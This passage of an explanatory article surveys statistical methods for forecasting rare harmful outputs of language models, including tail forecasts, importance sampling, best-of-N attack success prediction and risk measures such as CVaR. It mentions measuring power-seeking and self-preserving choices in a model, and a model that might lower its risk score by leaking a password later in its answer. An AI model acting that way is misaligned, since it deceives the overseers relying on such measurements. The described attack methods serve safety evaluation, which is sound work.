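The same line gives the behaviour frequency. To find what fraction of questions produce a harmful answer at least half the time, the pharmacy solves Q(n) = 50% and gets about one in 47 million. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random. They draw from the test data for ordinary queries and from the fitted line for the rarest ones.

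### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to draw out information about making or handling the substance. They used a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 of these, then compared the forecast with the actual worst query. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024.

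They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
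| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been wrong by far more. The forecasts are accurate enough to tell a risk of one in a million from one in ten, but too rough to check a threshold such as 50 per million.

The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The log-normal curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extreme ones. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the Gumbel-tail method's tendency to overestimate to the fitting procedure. The usual estimates of the top test scores' rarity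 tend to make the line too steep, so the forecast comes out too high even when the tail has exactly the assumed shape.

Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions in less hostile conditions. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a deployer gives a model before a conversation starts) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. For each prompt, they measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do when free to act, so the result is better evidence for the forecasting method than for how the model would behave.

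The deployments in these checks were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. A provider with a billion queries a day would have to extrapolate much further, and nobody has measured how accurate that extrapolation would be.

### When extrapolation fails

**The test lacks a rare kind of query.** Suppose one pharmacy customer in 5,000 pastes in a whole hospital discharge letter, and the chatbot handles these letters badly. A test of 1,000 queries has only an 18% chance of including one, but the pharmacy would receive about four a day. The fitted line describes the ordinary questions and can't be used to predict how the chatbot will handle the letters. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can solve this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

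They found that the forecast also fails on real queries. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

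The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly. Fitting more than ten points reduces the noise but includes less extreme queries, where a curved tail may have a different slope.

Forecasts are quite noisy even when the shape is right. In the pharmacy example, another random test set could easily have given 0.5% or 2% for the 1-in-1,000 question instead of 1%. A line through the two measured points would then forecast 4% or 29% at 1 in 100,000, instead of 13%. A fit to ten points is steadier, but the highest score still influences it heavily. Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts over many random test sets halved the error for behaviour frequency.

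The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but queries change. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions that are almost identical by common statistical measures can still have arbitrarily different worst cases at a large enough scale. The forecast may therefore no longer hold even if a drift monitor detects no change in the average query.

Forecasts are particularly unreliable when attackers change their queries in response to the model. Jones and colleagues' simulated attackers wrote their queries in advance, but a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else, like the adaptive attacker in Wang and colleagues' conversation tests. A forecast based on fixed attack queries is therefore better read as an estimate for attackers who don't adapt to the model's responses.

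**The score measures a proxy for harm.** In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one exact sentence containing the dangerous information. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a key word given the start of the sentence, which is realistic only if attackers can write the beginning of the model's answer.

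The researchers therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and counting those that contained the key word anywhere. When a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. The key word is an imperfect sign of harm, since an answer can contain it without giving useful instructions.

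Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In a game where users try to extract a password from a small model, this cut the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords and made the worst leaks far less likely. They found similar gains in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but haven't tried it on frontier models. A model trained this way could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They sampled longer answers to check for this and found no leaks in 8,064 attempts per model.

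### Importance sampling

A forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities as inputs, and estimating these takes many samples when harm is rare. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing none. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sample from a proposal model, a version of the target model altered to be more prone to harm, and then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

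Let P(y) be the probability that the target model gives answer y to a query, and R(y) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is

Σ P(y) × h(y) = Σ R(y) × [P(y) / R(y)] × h(y), summed over all answers y.

The tester draws k answers from the proposal model, gives each harmful one the weight P(y)/R(y), adds up the weights and divides by k. This is the same correction as reweighting test queries to match real traffic, but applied to answers. The estimate is right on average if the proposal model can produce every harmful answer the target model can.

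Suppose the target model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the proposal model gives it once in ten. Among 500 answers from the proposal model, about 50 will be that answer. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. Fifty failures give a far more precise estimate than the zero or one that direct sampling would probably find.

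The proposal model also has to fail in the same ways as the target. Suppose half of the target's harmful probability lies in a second answer, which the proposal gives only once in a million tries. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be half the true value. If the second answer does turn up, it has a weight of 50, and the estimate jumps to about 10%, a thousand times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It is hard to notice because a sample full of failures looks informative even when a whole type of failure is missing.

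The ideal proposal model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model gives them, so a more harmful proposal is not always better. Nobody can build the ideal exactly, so Angell and colleagues tried different settings on a tenth of their queries and chose the proposal that came closest.

The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The reduction was largest for the rarest behaviours, but those estimates are also the hardest to check, because the reference estimates came from 10,000 direct samples and are noisy at such low rates.

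Another experiment tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to show why single answers are misleading. Each model first answered by always choosing the most probable next token, and then 10,000 answers to each request were sampled.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
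| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more. A buyer choosing the safer of the two would need to know how often users are likely to repeat a request.

These percentages are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which was another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer even for a model that never gave one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because it means the false-positive rate on that model's answers can't have been much above 1 in 50,000. The rate could still be higher for models that refuse in a different style.

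Small changes in wording also often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues tested this by having another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. The elicitation probability of a single query is therefore an unreliable measure of the risk for a whole topic.

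Estimates for many queries are more useful. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The researchers estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted this chance for the other 70%. Because they split the requests at random, rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

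The method requires the target model's weights, so an outside auditor who can only send queries can't use it. The experiments covered single questions to models that answer without reasoning first. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. This matters little for offensive text but could matter for an agent with access to real systems.

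Testers can also apply importance sampling to the queries. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Wu and Hilton introduced this approach for language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it to compare models that almost always succeed. The method identifies inputs that tend to cause errors, tests more of those, and reweights the results. The estimated failure rates of models with accuracy above 99.9% still differed by a factor of up to 2.4, a difference that an ordinary benchmark score would hide.

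### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another approach splits one rare event into several more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes an absurdly long answer, a tester can find the length that 10% of answers exceed, then generate new prompts similar to the ones that exceeded it. The tester finds the length that 10% of the new answers exceed, and continues in this way. If 30% of answers pass the final limit after three such stages, the estimated probability is

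0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

Each stage needs only enough samples to measure a fairly common event.

Eshra and colleagues use this method in RareTrap, which needs only a model's answers and therefore works on commercial models. They applied it to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of very long answers. They also measured endlessly repeating answers on the open models. Both kinds of answers waste computing power, and a program can measure them without a harm judge.

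Working in stages requires a way to move gradually from one prompt to a similar one. RareTrap turns random points in a mathematical space into strings of tokens, so nearby points tend to give similar prompts. These prompts don't represent what customers type, and the probabilities changed considerably when the researchers built the prompts with a different model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

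Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to the answers to a fixed prompt. Their method pauses the model partway through its answers and uses its internal activations to shift the sampling budget towards answers that seem likely to become harmful. It samples only from the original model, so testers don't have to find a good proposal model, but they still need access to the activations.

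### How many attempts before a failure

A deployer who lets users regenerate an answer may find a number of attempts more useful than a probability. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define the time-to-unsafe-sampling T of a prompt as the number of answers a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. If the answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, then

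P(T > t) = (1 − p)ᵗ,

and the average of T is 1/p. For p = 0.1%, the first unsafe answer comes after 1,000 attempts on average, but there is a 10% chance that it comes within the first 106. A deployer who sets a limit on attempts should therefore use a lower bound instead of the average.

Testers usually stop before an unsafe answer appears. If a prompt produces 500 safe answers, they know only that T, the number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one, is above 500. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they use survival analysis, which is designed for such incomplete records.

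Davidov and colleagues first train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, how many answers can likely be sampled before one is unsafe. They then check the predictions on a separate set of prompts. For each of these, they use a weighted random draw to decide whether to sample as many answers as the check requires or none. A sampled prompt that had a one-in-four chance of being chosen counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts they skipped. They then adjust the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer sooner than predicted is at most 10%. This adjustment is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a cut-off from past errors without assuming a particular distribution.

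The result is a lower bound L(x) for each prompt, with

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 90%

for a new prompt X, apart from a correction that shrinks as the calibration set grows. The guarantee doesn't require a prompt's answers to be independent of each other. Once the calibration is complete, finding the bound for a new prompt takes a single run of the prediction model.

In one test, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions of about 99,000 sentence openings, and a classifier labelled the toxic ones. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of new prompts at every sampling budget. The raw predictions were too conservative, and a simpler way of dividing up the samples gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

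The 90% guarantee holds on average over all prompts. If the pharmacy stopped monitoring the prompts with the highest bounds, more than 10% of them could fail early. The guarantee also depends on new prompts coming from the same distribution as the old ones. It applies to what the classifier labels toxic, which people may judge differently.

### Predicting the effect of repeated attacks

An attacker can repeat a request thousands of times and needs only one success. Testers often report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If A(N) is that share when the attacker makes up to N attempts at each request, then A(1) can be low while A(1,000) is close to 100%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a method for predicting A(N) for large N from a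 small number of attempts.

A test of, say, 100 attempts per request can miss requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000. A request with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt has a 90% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, and a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000. Calculating the risk over 1,000 attempts directly from the measured success rate would put that risk at zero for any request with no successes in the test.

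SABER instead treats the success probability θ as varying between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that resist all N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N over this curve. For large N, it is approximately

1 − A(N) ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. Dividing this formula for N attempts by the same formula for the n attempts in the test removes C:

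1 − A(N) ≈ (1 − A(n)) × (n / N)^α.

Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 75% if α is 0.2, 84% if α is 0.4, and 94% if α is 0.8. A larger α means faster growth, which contradicts one remark in the paper. When α is small, many requests have a success probability very close to zero, so they usually take many attempts to succeed.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious approach. One of the attacks randomly changes letters and capitals in the request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, its actual success rate was 92.6% according to one judge, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious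 approach 77.2%. Nine of SABER's twelve predictions were somewhat too low, so a developer should allow for a higher actual rate.

The number of attempts also changed which attack looked more dangerous. On GPT-4.1-mini, the letter-changing attack succeeded less often on the first try than an attack that adds computer-generated text to the request, but it had overtaken the other attack by 15 attempts. A developer who ranked the two by first-try success would therefore have underestimated the danger of the letter-changing attack when attackers can try repeatedly.

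SABER was tested on attacks that already succeeded often, over a tenfold increase in attempts. A test with few successes gives little information about α, and a small error in α distorts the prediction more with every further tenfold increase. The formula also treats attempts at the same request as independent, with a constant probability of success. An attacker who learns from refusals would succeed sooner than predicted, while a provider that blocks accounts after repeated harmful requests could stop the attacker long before 1,000 attempts.

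## Turning a spread of losses into one number

Once every output or event has a loss, an analyst has to choose a number to summarise the distribution of losses.

### Mean, value at risk and CVaR

The mean is the average loss. Value at risk (VaR) at 95% is the smallest number that losses exceed no more than 5% of the time. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 95%, which banks also call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Here are the three numbers for two invented chatbots over 100 typical months.

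| | Steady chatbot | Chatbot with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Months with no loss | 90 | 90 |
| Months with a loss of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Months with a loss of 500 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 21.2 |
| VaR at 95% | 20 | 20 |
| CVaR at 95% | 20 | 404 |

VaR is the same for both chatbots because it marks only where the worst 5% begins. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats all three summaries as weighted averages of the losses at each percentile. The mean weights every percentile equally, VaR puts all the weight on one, and CVaR spreads it evenly over the worst ones.

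The unit of loss matters as much as the summary statistic. The pharmacy's chatbot fails on 29 queries in a million, so its per-query VaR is zero at both 95% and 99.99%. Its CVaR at 95% is exactly 20 times its mean, because the worst 5% of queries include every failure along with many harmless answers. Among systems that fail on fewer than 5% of queries, ranking by this CVaR therefore gives the same order as ranking by the mean.

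To learn anything more from CVaR, the pharmacy has to add up losses over a month or a year, or look at a much narrower tail. Suppose one of the 29 failures has a loss of 1,000 and the others have a loss of 1 each. The average over the worst ten queries in a million is then about 101, but nearly all of that comes from a single event, and rare failures are hard to estimate.

### Coherence

In 1999 the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. They called a measure with all four "coherent". In the table, L is a loss that depends on chance and ρ(L) is its risk.

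| Property | Formula | Meaning for a set of deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A deployment that never does more harm than another can't have a higher risk |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | A certain extra loss of 10 raises the risk by 10 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(aL) = a × ρ(L), for a ≥ 0 | Three copies that always fail together have three times the risk of one |
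| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | Two deployments together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

The mean and CVaR have all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. For example, suppose a company runs two deployments, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 in a year and no loss otherwise.

| | One deployment | Two that fail independently | Two that always fail together |
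|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 100 | 4% | 7.68% | 0 |
| Chance of losing 200 | 0 | 0.16% | 4% |
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR at 95% | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

Each deployment has a VaR of zero because its 4% chance of loss is below 5%. The independent pair has a 7.84% chance of some loss, so its VaR is 100. For CVaR, the worst 5% of cases for one deployment consist of 4% with a loss of 100 and 1% with no loss, which average 80. For the independent pair, they consist of 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, which average 103.2, well below the two deployments' combined CVaR of 160.

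The last column shows a more serious problem with VaR than the broken axiom. Two products built on the same model may well fail together, which makes a loss of 200 far more likely, yet VaR falls back to zero. A regulator who required a VaR of zero from each product separately would approve a hundred such products, with an expected total loss of 400 a year.

The regulator can add the separate CVaRs to get an upper limit on the CVaR of the total loss. This limit holds however the failures are related, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate a correlation. The limit can be loose (here it is 160, against an actual CVaR of 103.2).

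Some texts define CVaR as the average of losses at or above VaR. For smoothly spread losses, this equals the average over the worst 5% of cases. For the lumpy losses above, it gives 4 for each deployment and 102 for the independent pair, so subadditivity fails again. A standard that names CVaR should therefore specify the average over the worst 5% of cases.

Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four for physical harm. A hospital that can treat ten poisoned customers may not be able to treat a thousand, so a hundred times as many injuries could do more than a hundred times the harm. An analyst can account for this by assigning the larger event more than a hundred times the loss.

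### Checking a forecast against events

A risk figure for next year is a forecast, and a regulator may later want to know which of two companies forecast better. The usual method gives each forecast x a penalty S(x, y), where y is what happened. The company with the lower average penalty is judged the better forecaster.

The penalty for forecast errors has to suit the quantity being forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated three forecasters predicting a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One knew how the prices arose and always forecast the true mean. The other two knew nothing, and one always answered 5 while the other always answered 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, but the one who always answered 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the one who always answered 5 had the lowest error relative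 to the forecast. Absolute error rewards a forecast of the median, which in this simulation was less than half the mean.

A quantity is elicitable if some penalty has the lowest expected value when, and only when, the forecast is exactly right. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as the penalty. So is VaR at 95%, with a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short.

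CVaR is not elicitable, as an example with two systems shows. One is the deployment with a 4% chance of losing 100, and the other always loses 80. Both have a CVaR of 80 over the worst 5% of outcomes. If the correct CVaR forecast always minimised some expected penalty, a forecast of 80 would minimise it for each system. That forecast would also minimise it for a coin toss between them, since the expected penalty for the coin toss is the average of the two. But the coin toss gives a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 80, so its CVaR is (2% × 100 + 3% × 80) / 5% = 88. The penalty would therefore favour 80 over the correct forecast of 88, so no such penalty can exist.

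According to *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), people in various quarters used this result to argue for VaR over CVaR, until Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the two are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. A company has to report both its VaR, V, and its CVaR, C. One penalty that works when C is positive is

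[V + max(y − V, 0) / 0.05] / C + log C.

The expected value of the part in square brackets is lowest when V is the true VaR, and that lowest value is the true CVaR. The whole expression is then lowest when C is the true CVaR. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes the simpler option of testing the VaR forecast and then testing the CVaR forecast given that VaR. The expectile is both coherent and elicitable by itself, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes. It minimises a squared error that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which is harder to explain to a board than "the average of the worst 5%".

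A fair comparison is always possible for an elicitable risk measure, but it may need more data than anyone has. For example, ten years of monthly losses include only about six months in the worst 5%.

### Comparing whole distributions

A buyer can compare models without picking a percentage. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) ranks models by stochastic dominance, a tool economists use to compare investments, using scores where higher is better. One model has first-order dominance over another if its score is at least as high at every percentile. It has second-order dominance if the average of its worst p% of scores is at least as high for every p, which amounts to comparing CVaR at every level. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk would choose a model with second-order dominance over the other.

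The two models' curves usually cross, so neither dominates completely. Nitsure and colleagues therefore square the gaps between the curves and add up the squares. For each model, they compute the share of the total that comes from where that model is worse. They then rank the models by their average share against all the other models.

They also combined several metrics for each answer by replacing each score with its percentile among the answers of all the models, then taking a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. With equal weights, an answer at the 1st percentile for toxicity and the 99th for relevance gets about 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.50. A very bad result on one metric is therefore hard to offset with a good result on another.

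One test used eight automatic metrics to score 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts how often a model beats its rivals but not how badly it loses. In a test of toxic text from five models, MPT-30B was the least toxic, and the Llama 2 models became more toxic as they grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Second-order dominance, which gives more weight to the tail, produced the same ranking as first-order dominance. The ranking changed when the toxicity classifier was given the prompt as well as the completion, with Falcon-40B rising from fourth to second.

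These models are all old now, but the method has two weaknesses that would remain with newer ones. Percentiles discard the size of a harm, so if the worst answer in the pool became a thousand times more dangerous, no ranking would change. They are also relative to the pool, so some model will come first even if all of them are dangerous. The method can therefore help a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the top-ranked model is safe enough, which a regulator would need to know.

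The geometric mean also ignores overlap between metrics. Insults and profanity often occur together, and an answer that contains both is penalized twice for much the same fault. Nitsure and colleagues tried an alternative that accounts for this overlap. It matched ChatGPT's ratings of the same answers more closely, but it was less stable in small samples and took an hour and a half instead of under a second.

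### Keeping CVaR below a limit

Other methods adjust a system until its tail loss is acceptable. An early one, Prompt Risk Control from 2023, computes upper bounds on measures such as CVaR for several candidate prompts, so that a deployer can reject prompts whose bounds exceed a limit.

Chen and colleagues adjust a filter that screens a model's answers for toxicity. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a classifier scores each one, and the filter keeps those that score below a cut-off. If none remain, the system declines to answer. The researchers choose the cut-off using a sample of prompts for which people have rated all the answers. The loss for each prompt is the worst human rating among the answers kept, so raising the cut-off can never reduce it. The researchers start from the strictest cut-off, compute an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of this loss at each one, and choose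 the last cut-off before the bound exceeds the limit.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier disagrees with people, but a poor classifier increases the computation needed because the model has to write more answers before one passes. In tests on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, CVaR stayed within the limit on held-out prompts, and the computation needed fell as the classifier's agreement with the ratings rose. However, the "human" ratings came from a standard toxicity classifier, and the classifier under test was a version of it retrained on biased data.

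These tests also used only wide tails, the narrowest being the worst 10% of prompts, or about 600 of the 6,000 used to set the cut-off. A tail of one in a million would contain no data. The confidence bound is exact only as the sample grows without limit, and it covers only prompts like those in the sample. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly and builds the adjustment into training. It too requires exchangeable losses that can only move in one direction as the setting changes.

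### Composite scores and CoRIx

VaR and CVaR summarise losses measured in one unit. Evaluators who want to combine toxicity, user complaints and broken rules often have no common unit, so they build a composite score instead.

NIST's recent Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), for example, combines ratings in a measurement tree, described in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The leaves are individual ratings by users and trained annotators, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier. Each node above summarises the nodes below it. CoRIx combines ratings into question scores, question scores into annotator and user scores, and those into a score for each of three kinds of test: scripted prompts, attacks by human testers, and ordinary use. It uses means at these lower levels, with some medians for ordinary use, and takes the highest of the three test scores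 as the final result.

NIST (2025) published the scores at every node for three applications from its pilot, so anyone can recompute the result under a different rule.

| Rule | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the three tests (CoRIx) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |
| Median of the three tests | 2.36 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Highest score on any single question | 7.41 | 7.42 | 9.00 |

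NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each application did a different task. Within one column, the outcome depends on the rule. With a limit of 5, the meal planner passes by the mean or median but fails by the CoRIx rule or by its worst question. The travel planner's 7.41 is for superfluous information, which is annoying but hardly dangerous.

Taking the highest test score is cautious, but it favours noisy tests. If all three true scores were 4 and each measurement had an independent standard error of 1, the highest measured score would average about 4.8. The meal planner's score of 6.30 came from the scripted prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues note that small samples produced the high scores it is based on.

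The means at lower levels have the opposite fault. The score for scripted prompts is the mean of five question scores, including one for guardrail violations, such as suggesting an ingredient the user is allergic to. An application with the worst possible score of 10 for violations and 0 on the other four would score 2 on that test, lower than the TV guide's 2.29.

Equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and here it counts an allergic reaction the same as a poorly worded reply. NIST planned to study weights and to carry uncertainty through the tree. In September 2026, after the pilot, it published a planning manual for similar evaluations. The tree's main strength is that it keeps the parts visible. Greenberg and colleagues define an ordering in which one tree ranks below another only if it is no higher at any node, so applications with mixed results are not ranked against each other.

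### Belief-at-Risk and the effect of safeguards

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes a composite for agents that act on uncertain beliefs. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as a calm market or a crisis. Its Belief-at-Risk is

H × (1 + D) × CVaR.

H is the entropy of the agent's probabilities, scaled from 0 (one state is certain) to 1 (all states are equally likely). D measures how far the probabilities have moved since the previous step, and CVaR is calculated from recent losses.

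Because the formula multiplies by H, a completely certain agent has a Belief-at-Risk of zero, no matter how wrong it is or how large the losses are. With four states and no recent change in beliefs, an agent that puts 99.9% probability on one state gets about 1/150 the score of an agent that considers all four equally likely. Dixon acknowledges that a confident agent with a wrong model can be high risk, but the formula gives such an agent the lowest scores. For example, a pharmacy chatbot that was sure a remedy contained no paracetamol would get a very low score even if it was wrong and the mistake was dangerous.

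Dixon's case study used a language model to judge the state of the US stock market from 2021 to 2025. Belief-at-Risk peaked between March and June 2025, when tariffs and then conflict in the Middle East unsettled markets. The study did not test whether Belief-at-Risk predicts losses from mistaken beliefs.

To account for safeguards, Dixon multiplies the risk by 1 − κ, where κ is the effectiveness of the controls:

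κ = 1 − (incidents after) / (incidents before).

If human approval cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, κ is 0.8 and a fifth of the risk remains. But this calculation gives every incident equal weight, whatever its loss. If 95 of the 100 incidents had a loss of 1 and five had a loss of 1,000, reviewers who stopped 80 of the small ones and none of the large ones would still achieve a κ of 0.8, while the total loss would fall by less than 2%. The estimate is also unreliable when there are few incidents. A fall from five incidents to one also gives 0.8, but a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 11% of the time if the control did nothing.

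To combine several categories of risk, Dixon adds up (1 − κ) × λ × R across them, where R is a category's risk and λ is its weight. He suggests setting the weights by each category's share of past losses. Suppose the pharmacy has a risk of 20 from privacy leaks and 500 from injuries, with no controls.

| Weights | Privacy leaks | Injuries | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 260 |
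| Past losses, with a few injuries | 95% | 5% | 44 |
| Past losses, with no injuries so far | 100% | 0% | 20 |

The composite falls by a factor of 13 although the system has not changed. This rule gives zero weight to a catastrophe that has never happened.

Analysts often estimate the combined miss rate of several safeguards by multiplying the individual rates, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of harmful answers overall. The last column below keeps that rate but assumes that 1% of harmful answers get past every safeguard, perhaps because they are in a language none of them handles, and that misses among the rest are independent.

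| Number of safeguards | Harmful answers that get through, if independent | With a shared 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

With four safeguards, assuming that they fail independently understates the risk a hundredfold. As with a model and a single filter, only testing the safeguards together can reveal this. If the pharmacy sent 1,000 harmful answers through three safeguards in a row, it would expect one to get through if the safeguards failed independently, and about 11 if they shared the blind spot.

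## Setting a threshold that keeps error below a chosen level

A deployer can also choose an acceptable error rate and then adjust the system until its error rate stays below that level. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do this with a filter and a set of labelled examples.

### How conformal risk control works

The pharmacy could apply conformal risk control in five steps.

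1. It collects n past questions with the chatbot's answers, and a pharmacist labels each answer harmful or harmless. This is the calibration set.
2. A program gives every answer a risk score. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, for example, score an answer by how closely it agrees with the model's other answers to the same question, which takes no labels once the system is in use.
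3. The chatbot shows answers that score below a threshold and sends the other questions to a pharmacist. A caution setting, λ, moves the threshold. The higher λ is, the more questions go to the pharmacist.
4. Each calibration case i gets a loss Lᵢ(λ), which is 1 if a harmful answer would reach the customer at that setting and 0 otherwise. More caution can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged.
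5. The pharmacy chooses a target, α, and uses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1.

The expected loss on the next question is then at most α. The method also works for graded losses, such as the share of important facts that an answer leaves out.

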